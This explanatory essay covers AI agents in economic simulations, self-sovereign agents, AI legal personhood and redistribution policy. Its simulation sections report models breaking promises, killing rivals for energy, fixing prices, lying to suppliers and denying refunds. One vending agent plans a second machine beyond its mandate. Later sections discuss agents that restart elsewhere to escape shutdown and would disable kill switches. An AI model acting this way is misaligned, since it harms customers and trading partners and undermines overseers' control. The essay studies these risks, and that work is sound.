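In half of the main experiment's worlds, the elected leader decided which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random.

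Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles each agent had received so far and one for the energy it held. Giving the leader real power raised this measure by 0.085 (0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds). To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, they recalculated it for all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model family. Ten of the 400 gave a gap at least as large, for a p-value of 0.025, the highest they had agreed in advance to accept.

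Almost all of the increase in inequality was in energy, where the Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. Agents that drop out are counted as having no energy, so a world in which one agent outlasts the other five has an energy Gini coefficient of 0.83 even if the survivor has almost no energy left. The increase may therefore reflect how long agents lasted more than how much energy they accumulated.

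Leaders with power gave themselves more of the work, which made these worlds more unequal. But they also left fewer days with no work assigned, and the longest time an agent went without work fell from 5.7 days to 4.2.

Leaders could also trade work for votes. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle and first choice of category in return for its support, but after winning gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking the promise. Across the 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang identified 54 promises of work, of which candidates kept 15 and clearly broke two. The other 37 could not be judged because some necessary condition was not met, such as the candidate winning.

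### When running out of energy has no consequences

In four further worlds, agents had energy balances and could make transfers, but running out of energy had no effect. All the agents lasted the full 25 days. They made one transfer, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where energy mattered. The two GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 fewer transfers, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any even when energy mattered. The drop is consistent with agents giving energy mainly to keep each other running.

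Agents kept competing for work even though the energy they earned from it no longer had any use. The four worlds had 89 contested elections. Promises of work rose from 9 to 36, with all of the increase coming from the two DeepSeek worlds. The longest time an agent went without work rose from 4 days to almost 8. Leaders favoured agents that had already received more work than the rest on half of the days, up from 15% before. Some of this was because more agents survived to compete for the same three puzzles.

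Agents might behave this way because they always want a higher balance, because training taught them to attempt any puzzle they can get, or because they had little to do besides contest elections. Zhang and Shang's results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that agents may compete for something they don't need.

The agents' instructions affected their behavior less than the consequences they faced did. When Zhang and Shang removed the prompt's usual instruction to survive from four worlds but kept the energy rules, agents made 14 transfers that kept another agent running, compared with 12 in matching worlds that kept the instruction. In another four worlds, they replaced the political words with neutral symbols, and agents still competed to decide who got the work.

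### Sharing and killing on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed large language model agents in an adapted version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put and 150 to create a new agent. It gains 50 units when it finds an energy source, and dies if it runs out. It can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The basic prompt gives the agents these rules but no goal.

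When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o mini reproduced without anyone telling them to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, while others saved more first. The eight models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a longer test with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared. Once the GPT-4.1 mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were, as agents with a goal that can be satisfied might. The GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This isn't evidence of hoarding, because moving uses more energy than staying put, though it does look more open-ended.

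In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Killing the other could extend an agent's life by about 20 turns, but the survivor would still run out of energy. In a separate test, agents had to fetch treasure by either a safe route or one through poison that would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Followed the safe route | Followed the poisoned route |
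|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials, yet it went through the poison every time, as the other two did. So models that were willing to kill for energy didn't always refuse to die for a task.

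Refusing the poisoned route isn't clear evidence of a survival instinct either. The prompt said that stepping on the poison would soon kill an agent, so an agent might have turned back because it expected to die before reaching the treasure. A test in which the agent died only after delivering the treasure would distinguish the two motives.

### Agents told to make as much money as possible

The closest test of an open-ended economic goal is a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Andon Labs tells the model to maximise its profits and says that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

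This goal has no upper limit, but it has a deadline, and one machine can serve only so many customers. The model therefore can't keep turning profits into more machines, the way the smelter's machines might. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all charge at least $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

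An agent that seeks profit has reason both to make such a deal and to break it. Suppose 90 tourists a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest machine. If three machines all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. A machine that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60 until the others follow. With nobody to enforce the deal, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's account of trade.

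Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements. It also began selling goods to its rivals. It offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. This was the closest any agent in the tests came to expanding its means of production beyond what its owner had given it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still won the July round with about $7,400, against about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

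An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, profited from scarcity in another way. It sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those that had run short, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

The next round shows that behaviour can change considerably between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four Arena games between them. None of the three colluded, though Opus 5.5 considered it about 30 times and rejected it each time.

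| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition reduced each model's earnings by 12% to 27%. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. It also multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as the prices of a distributor that had closed. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

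GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals and wrote itself a policy of not telling suppliers when they sent an order twice. Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and Opus 5 had deliberately ignored customers who were due a refund.

These agents took money from others in ways a decent owner might well forbid. But GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance of any model, $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. An agent told to maximise profit can therefore do well without deception.

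### What the designs can tell us

The experiments gave agents different motives, and none had many independent runs.

| Experiment | What the designers told agents to want | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Economics* | To survive, except in four worlds | 24 worlds, plus one without paid work |
| Sugarscape-style killing test | Nothing | Probably six per model and prompt |
| Vending-Bench Arena | As much money as possible | Six games with Opus 5, four in September |

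Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials in the killing test, but all their percentages are multiples of one-sixth. If there were six trials per prompt, GPT-4o attacked in five under the ordinary prompt and in one when told it was a game. If calling it a game made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Having many agents in each run doesn't make up for having few runs, because agents in the same world influence each other. Zhang and Shang rightly count each world as one observation.

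An agent can still have a goal when its prompt doesn't give it one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival habits from human writing, which often describes people trying to stay alive. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This sounds a lot like science fiction, and a prompt that lists killing among the available actions may encourage that kind of response.

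Masumori and Ikegami interpret the effect of the game sentence as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, but the opposite interpretation seems at least as plausible. An agent that strongly wanted to stay alive would have the same reason to attack in a game where it could die, whereas an agent continuing a familiar kind of story might change its behaviour when the story changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with or without the sentence, which doesn't fit either interpretation particularly well.

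When Zhang and Shang replaced words such as "leader" and "election" with neutral labels, the agents kept competing. This is only partial evidence against imitation, because a model could still recognise an election from its rules. Their energy comparison is more informative because it changed what happened to agents as well as how the prompt described it.

The vending models knew they were in a simulation, so their lies don't necessarily show that they would lie elsewhere, just as a person who lies in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest in real life. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. The company treats its results as individual observations, too few to rank the models' honesty confidently. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*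 reports more pronounced misconduct in the Arena than in solo runs, and attributes this to competition, a channel for messages and weak oversight, all of which could exist in an economy.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) proposes instead that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then find ways to justify what they do. This would help explain why successive models differ so much when given the same instruction.

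Vending-Bench also doesn't compare limited and unlimited goals, so we can't tell how much of the misconduct came from the lack of a limit. A model told to earn only $5,000 might still fix prices until it reached the target, but it would have much less reason to plan a second machine.

None of these simulations includes people who could lose their heating or homes, though some simulated customers can lose a refund. The agents also can't build power stations, buy land or change the law, so the results are better evidence of how agents bargain and cheat than of who would end up with an economy's fixed factors.

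Simulated profits also may not carry over to real markets. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invented real businesses and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. One that printed funeral programmes lost $503 on two sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is very little time to build a business, but the ranking shows why an agent with a goal of unlimited profit doesn't always gather resources. The agents couldn't find a profitable use for their money, so the one that spent very little did best.

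## Whether machines could hold resources without a human owner

The $1,000 that each of those businesses started with never belonged to the model that spent it. The law treats an AI system as property, so it can't own anything or make a contract in its own name, and whatever it earns belongs to a person or a company. A machine might get around these limits by making all the decisions for a company that held assets, or by controlling money that legally belonged to someone else.

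### The law as it stands

Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent actor. In 2025, a federal judge let a Florida lawsuit go ahead against the developers of a chatbot that the suit blamed for a teenager's suicide.

Some American states have gone further and written the rule into statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's became law in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in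 the state Senate. Bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington were still pending in June.

Several of these bills are only incidentally about AI. Washington's was a response to a city whose voters had given a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's law excludes software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code, which probably changes little in practice. The term still covers corporations, according to LegiPlex, another bill tracker, so the law doesn't stop a machine from running one.

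The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from holding title to land, financial accounts or digital assets, and from serving as directors or managers of any company. Everything an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". These could be three different firms, and the bill doesn't say which would have priority. Its sponsor wants courts to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind", as he put it in Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill would rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want machines to have.

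### Companies without people

A company can own land, sign contracts and sue, so a machine that controlled one would have most of the practical benefits of ownership. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows this through the limited liability company, or LLC, a kind of business whose members can largely write their own rules. A founder could commit an LLC to follow a program's decisions and then leave, so that the company had no members. The program would then direct the LLC, which is a legal person, without becoming a legal person itself.

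Critics reply that courts would find some way to prevent this. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether an empty company differs from one with thousands of members who may act only if they all agree, and so never act. He adds that other states usually let the law of a company's home state govern its internal affairs, so a single permissive state might be enough. In an interview with Cambridge University Press, Bayern says that the technique works today but that everything in law is subject to dispute. A court ruling on what happens when an empty company can't pay its debts would make it easier to judge whether the technique works.

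Delaware, the legal home of most of America's largest companies, is considering a more supervised version. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage. The company could own property and sue or be sued in its own name. Nay runs Norm Ai, which turns law into software, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, so this description comes from the proposal's supporters.

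Each company would have one member, a person or an entity, who had to keep it adequately funded. The company would have to log its activities and tell anyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. According to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

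The AI company would own its assets, but its member would own something close to the equity in the company. The company would therefore still have a human owner, unless the member was itself an AI company. Since the member need not be a person, legislators would need a rule to stop AI companies from owning one another.

Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation", in which human shareholders would be optional, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports. The draft went to Congress in May 2026. It would still require some people, including a compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply, according to The Next Web (2026).

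JBizNews reports that ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, claims its agent Manfred formed a company for itself, registering an LLC in Ohio and obtaining a federal tax number without direct instruction. Even if the claim is true, filling in the forms for a company doesn't make an agent its owner, just as it wouldn't make a solicitor's clerk the owner.

### Control without title

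A bank has to know who its customer is, so a machine can't open an account except through a person or company. A cryptocurrency wallet has no such requirement, because anyone who holds its secret key can spend what is in it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), which proposes that machines trade as economic peers of people, notes that generating a key requires no government approval.

The smelter's machines might keep $1 million in a wallet to which only they had the key. Under Ohio's bill, the money would belong to whoever was responsible for the machines. But the machines could still spend it, and the legal owner couldn't without recovering the key from the machines' computers. A court order wouldn't move the money without the key either.

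With delegated accounts, the legal owner keeps more control over the resources. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes the company's own product, in which each agent runs an LLC with a bank account and a corporate card. The human operator's parent company owns all of the LLC and receives its revenue, and the operator goes through an identity check before the account opens. If the agent misbehaves, the operator can cancel the card and dissolve the LLC.

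People can also lose control while continuing to sign everything. A manager who approves 1,000 of the smelter's purchases in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. The purchases would normally be valid even if the manager understood none of them, so a court could use the signature to establish who is answerable for a decision, but not who made it. Bayern gives the example of a colleague whose pay rise was due to go through in a bulk computer process. The rise was binding even though perhaps no person knew the amount.

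### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues describe an agent that would not need an owner's account or signature. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without continuing human involvement. It must have four properties:

- it works without a person overseeing it in real time
- it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor
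- it can move or restart elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down
- it changes its methods when conditions change

An agent could have some of these properties and lack others. Most current agents can do complicated work, but they stop when their sponsor stops paying. An agent that covered its own costs could still suddenly stop running if its only hosting company closed its account. To survive such closures, it would have to restart elsewhere faster than others could shut it down.

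Qu and colleagues' main claim is that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, because the separate abilities required already exist in some form and both autonomy and ways of earning money are improving. They accept that nobody has yet combined the abilities reliably. Agents still make small mistakes that build up over long jobs, and when they try to improve themselves they sometimes get worse at things they could already do.

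In the paper, a developer gives each agent its final goal, such as surviving or earning revenue, and the agent can change only how it pursues that goal. The agent's demand for resources would therefore begin with a human decision, but a goal such as earning revenue is open-ended, and the demand could continue after the developer had lost interest or died.

Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer agents that send some of their profits back, at least at first. Such an agent would still have a human beneficiary, but that person might not be able to switch it off.

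Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes sovereign agents from rogue ones. A rogue agent acts without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for it. A sovereign agent pays for its own computing, and no one could shut it down from a single place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, for example if it quietly supported itself by translating documents.

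Whether an agent is sovereign matters more for long-term competition over resources than whether it has gone rogue. A rogue agent still depends on its owner to pay its bills, and the owner has good reason to stop. A sovereign agent pays its own bills, so it could keep buying computing power for as long as it had customers.

### Whether such an agent could pay its way

Qu and colleagues say that an agent is self-funding when

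expected revenue ≥ cost of operation,

where the cost includes running the model, renting computers, paying for tools and transactions, and repeating failed work. They have little evidence that any agent has met this condition for long. In a 2025 test, even leading agents could complete only about 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date.

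They also cite a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax says one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, running an agent all week would cost $168, leaving $32 for storage, tools and other expenses. At $1.20 an hour, the agent would lose money. The earnings and the hourly price come from different systems, so they suggest how narrow the margin might be but don't show that any agent has broken even.

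Covering costs on average might not be enough. For example, an agent might have costs of $170 a week and a one-in-three chance each week of earning $600, otherwise earning nothing. Its average income would be $200 a week, which is more than its costs. But if it started with $300, there would be a 44% chance that it earned nothing in the first two weeks and couldn't pay its second bill. Qu and colleagues accept that an agent would need reserves. The easiest source would be a human sponsor, but that would make the agent less independent.

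Competition between agents could also remove the profit. Ball expects them to bid down the price of online piecework until the work provides only "subsistence". They would then resemble the machines in Korinek's model that have no human owner and no money. A large number of such agents could still use a lot of electricity in total.

Ball thinks many self-sovereign agents would commit or assist crime because it might pay better than legal work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to maximise revenue might discover this even if its developer meant no harm. Ball is very unsure how many self-sovereign agents there would be, since working alone might not be very profitable. The 15 real businesses that all lost money are a small piece of evidence that it would not be.

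### Who could cut it off

An agent that could pay its bills would still depend on others to do business with it. A hosting company could close its account, an AI company could refuse it access to a model, and a marketplace could ban it from selling its services. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread itself across companies and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer but not eliminate them.

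That seems right, but the number of agents matters a lot in an economy. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few could be important, citing early computer viruses as a precedent. This is a good reason to worry about security, but it doesn't show that a few agents renting servers would noticeably raise the price of a town's electricity.

A wallet also does little to help an agent acquire some of the resources most likely to stay scarce. It can pay for an hour of computing, but a land registry needs a legal owner for a site beside a substation, and a utility wants a customer it can bill and sue. To hold such assets securely, an agent would need a company or a cooperative person. In Korinek's model, people's survival depends on who owns the land, so company laws such as Delaware's may matter more in the long run than the rules for wallets.

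No documented case meets the whole definition. The best-known partial case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Spore.fun, another project, lets agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues say that most such systems have only one source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policy could ruin them. Buyers also probably wouldn't support thousands of imitators.

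Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, partly because some people, a few of them well funded, have told him they intend to release such agents deliberately. This makes it fairly plausible that a small number of these agents will exist in the near term, and they could run for a while on what their founders gave them. The evidence is much weaker that such agents could earn enough to compete with people for land or power.

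### What governments could do

Ohio's bill and Delaware's proposal both address the worry that people will use machines to escape responsibility, but in opposite ways. Ohio's bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable, so a person would always be liable instead. Under Delaware's proposal, the AI company would be liable for its own debts, and its member would usually lose no more than they had invested. The member would be liable for more only if they underfunded the company or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking.

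Critics think Delaware's version is too generous. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the law professor Christopher Bruner says the state has no overall strategy for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that James Comer, who chairs the committee, demanded documents about the plan in October 2026. He fears the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

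Suppose an AI company has $100,000 in capital, makes $20,000 a year, and has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the member can lose only the $100,000 in capital, an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so the member would go ahead. If the law required insurance against the full $50 million, the premium would be about $500,000 a year or more, and the member would give up the project. Delaware's funding requirement could have the same effect, but only if officials set it high enough.

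Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status that leaves less room for this. People could sue an agent, and courts could fine it, freeze its funds and make it carry insurance. Those who enabled its deployment or profited from it would also remain liable. The agent would not gain human-like rights. The proposal seems better than Delaware's arrangement at discouraging recklessness, although it would probably also discourage some useful businesses.

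Governments could also list the actions an agent may not take without a person's approval. Vladimir Putin called for this at a Russian AI conference in November 2026, saying that agents already make contracts and payments. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that he also wanted limits on agents' authority, and liability insurance for developers and for services that use AI. He asked digital platforms, banks and business groups to agree on rules and propose them to the government. Requiring approval would work best for rare and important decisions, such as buying a power station. A person who had to approve the smelter's 1,000 purchases a day would give each one very little scrutiny.

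Registration would tell courts and customers whom they were dealing with. Xu proposes that agents instead issue their own digital identities and build public reputations, with lasting records of misconduct. But if an identity is free to create, an agent with a bad record could start again with a new one. Requiring a deposit that the agent would forfeit for misconduct would make starting again more expensive.

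A ban on machines owning property would be fairly effective for land and bank accounts, where someone checks the owner's name. Ohio's bill would also give every agent a legal owner, because it defines an owner to include whoever created or deployed the system. That would help only if the authorities could find this person and the person could still control the agent.

None of these measures would do much about an agent whose creator was anonymous or dead. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring and controlling the agent's environment, for example by watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and checking that a human is involved in sensitive transactions. Hosting companies could refuse unregistered customers, but they would lose income, and the agent could move to a country whose hosts didn't require registration.

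## How resources could be allocated in a fully automated economy

Company law and registration help determine who can bid for scarce energy, but not how much each bidder gets. Suppose three people bid their entire budgets of 80, 15 and 5 for 100 units of energy, and the market divides it in proportion to their bids, so they get 80, 15 and 5 units. If a machine then joins and bids 900, total bids rise from 100 to 1,000, and the people's shares fall to 8, 1.5 and 0.5 units, even though their budgets haven't changed.

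If three people and a machine need a resource with a supply of 100 units, a government could give each person 10 units and auction the other 70. It could also take 285 from the machine, about 32% of its budget, and pay each person 95.

| | Richest person | Middle person | Poorest person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 80 | 15 | 5 | – |
| Machine joins with 900 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 90 |
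| Reserve of 30 units | 15.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 63 |
| Payments of 95 each | 17.5 | 11 | 10 | 61.5 |
| Reserve, machine has 9,900 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 69.3 |
| Payments of 95 each, machine has 9,900 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 96.2 |

The two policies have similar effects until the machine gets richer. The cash payments then buy almost nothing, while the reserve still gives everyone 10 units. If the government kept taxing the machine at 32%, each person would receive 1,045 and even the poorest could buy 10.5 units.

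### Korinek's three options

Korinek lists three policies to protect people from the scarcity of factors that nobody can reproduce. He describes each in only a line, but they seem to address different causes of rivalry.

A regular subsistence income addresses people's lack of money. Korinek notes that technology may reduce how much they need. This is plausible for manufactured goods, but less so for energy or land if machines are bidding up the price.

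A "human reservation" would give people restricted property rights. This would protect them from high prices, because someone who already has 10 units of energy doesn't have to outbid a machine for them. The reservation would probably have to bar people from permanently selling their rights. With the reserve in place, energy in the example costs about 14 per unit, so one year's 10 units are worth over 28 times the poorest person's budget. Selling some units might be sensible, but someone who sold the rights to all future units would be as exposed as the resident who sold a house to pay for food.

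Governments could also steer technical progress, which affects how much people and machines need the same things. More efficient machines might not help. If the smelter needed half as much electricity per tonne, it could pay up to $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $100, so the town would face stronger competition for electricity until the smelter ran out of customers for its metal. Better insulation for homes would be safer, as would machines that run on energy people can't easily use, such as sunlight in space.

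Governments could also keep human work valuable for longer by steering the development of technology. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe how a tax on robots could encourage firms to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. They add that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value, but that governments could still encourage technology that makes goods and services cheaper.

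### What governments could tax

Governments would need a way to fund a subsistence income. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that even if machines come to dominate human labour, governments could, under plausible conditions, use taxes that don't distort economic decisions to compensate people who lose out. But governments today rely heavily on taxing wages, which would raise little in an automated economy.

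Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as taking 20% of all wages and 20% of the wealth people start with. Unlike a tax on investment returns, it doesn't discourage saving.

But a consumption tax raises nothing from owners who don't consume. In the earlier example of two firms, the one that reinvested everything would pay no tax for 20 years while its machines multiplied. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect that governments will have to tax capital directly once AI systems absorb much of the output themselves.

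Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. A government takes a share of the capital each year and gives it to people. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. Suppose 100 units of the AI's capital would grow to 120 in a year without tax. A 4% tax takes 4.8 units and leaves 115.2, while a 10% tax takes 12 and leaves 108. The lower tax raises less in each of the first 15 years and more in every year after. If people are more reluctant to postpone consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate in this example is about 11%.

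The model does not include land or energy in fixed supply. With a 4% tax, people would receive at most about 4% of output each year, but they could still become very rich in anything machines can make more of. If the supply of energy were fixed at 100 units, however, and people and machines spent the same fraction of their budgets on it, people would get about 4 units no matter how much the economy grew.

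Taxes on fixed factors seem better suited to this problem, because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare-earth deposits as other fixed factors. In Korinek's model of people and machines, if machines owned all the land, a government could take half the rent and give it to people. This would support 129 people, the same number as if people owned half the land.

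The amount available might be small at first, because natural resources earn a small share of world income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of such proposals, also notes that it can be hard to separate the value of a site from the value of what stands on it. Energy is easier to tax because meters already record its use.

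*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think a robot tax may be difficult to define and administer, since someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a dishwasher is a robot. Other proposals would tax the tokens that AI models produce. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to lose its effect in the long run because AI software can spread to all available hardware, making hardware the scarce input. They predict that physical capital's share of income will approach 100% while AI software's share falls towards zero.

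Growiec and colleagues prefer policies that tax physical capital, including computers and robots, or spread its ownership. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave computers and robots untaxed as long as people still consume most output, since a tax would discourage firms from building them. Growiec and colleagues' framework leaves out how owners would respond to a tax, so it can't be used to estimate how much less firms would build. But where electricity is scarce, having fewer new data centres might benefit people who would otherwise have to bid against them for it.

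A cap on the number of machines would limit the bidding more directly. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Growiec and colleagues describe the plan, countries would agree to limit the total production of robots and computing hardware, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would have to buy permits before building, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines.

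### Giving people the capital

People could own the machines instead of taxing them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives citizens a payment, but no control beyond whatever influence they have as voters. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the state, also lets the state vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares and can vote them and collect dividends without going through the state.

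Korinek and Lockwood value public and individual shareholdings as a kind of insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces those wages, the shares should be worth much more. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

Suppose the three people in the energy example own the machine equally. If it pays out its whole budget of 900, each has another 300 to spend, and they get 38, 31.5 and 30.5 units. If it pays no dividend and spends the 900 on energy, they get only 8, 1.5 and 0.5. Broad ownership therefore helps only if shareholders can make a company pay dividends, even when its managers, human or artificial, would prefer to expand.

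Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that lets the owner shut the equipment down or even destroy it. A citizen could then withhold capital as a striking worker withholds labour. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad version would endanger critical infrastructure, but they use it to show how direct people's control could become. But a machine with an open-ended goal would have good reason to disable the switch, so people would have to keep checking that it worked.

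### Separate markets for machines

Governments could also try to keep machine bidders apart from human ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The main design choice is its permeability, meaning how much it and the human economy can affect each other. Agents that trade with ordinary money in ordinary markets are in a fully permeable economy. Designers could reduce permeability by giving agents their own currency and having people oversee its exchange for dollars, but a completely sealed market would be useless to anyone outside it.

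Separating the agents' economy from the human one is mainly meant to contain crises such as the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. Tomašev and colleagues expect the boundary to be highly permeable by default, because no single actor controls it. A company that kept its agents inside a sandbox might lose business to one that didn't.

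Even if the agents used a separate currency, they would still run on computers that need electricity. If the computers' owners bought that electricity on the open market, the smelter's town would pay more for its own. Protecting the town would require a limit on the sandbox's electricity, which would be much like reserving the remaining supply for people.

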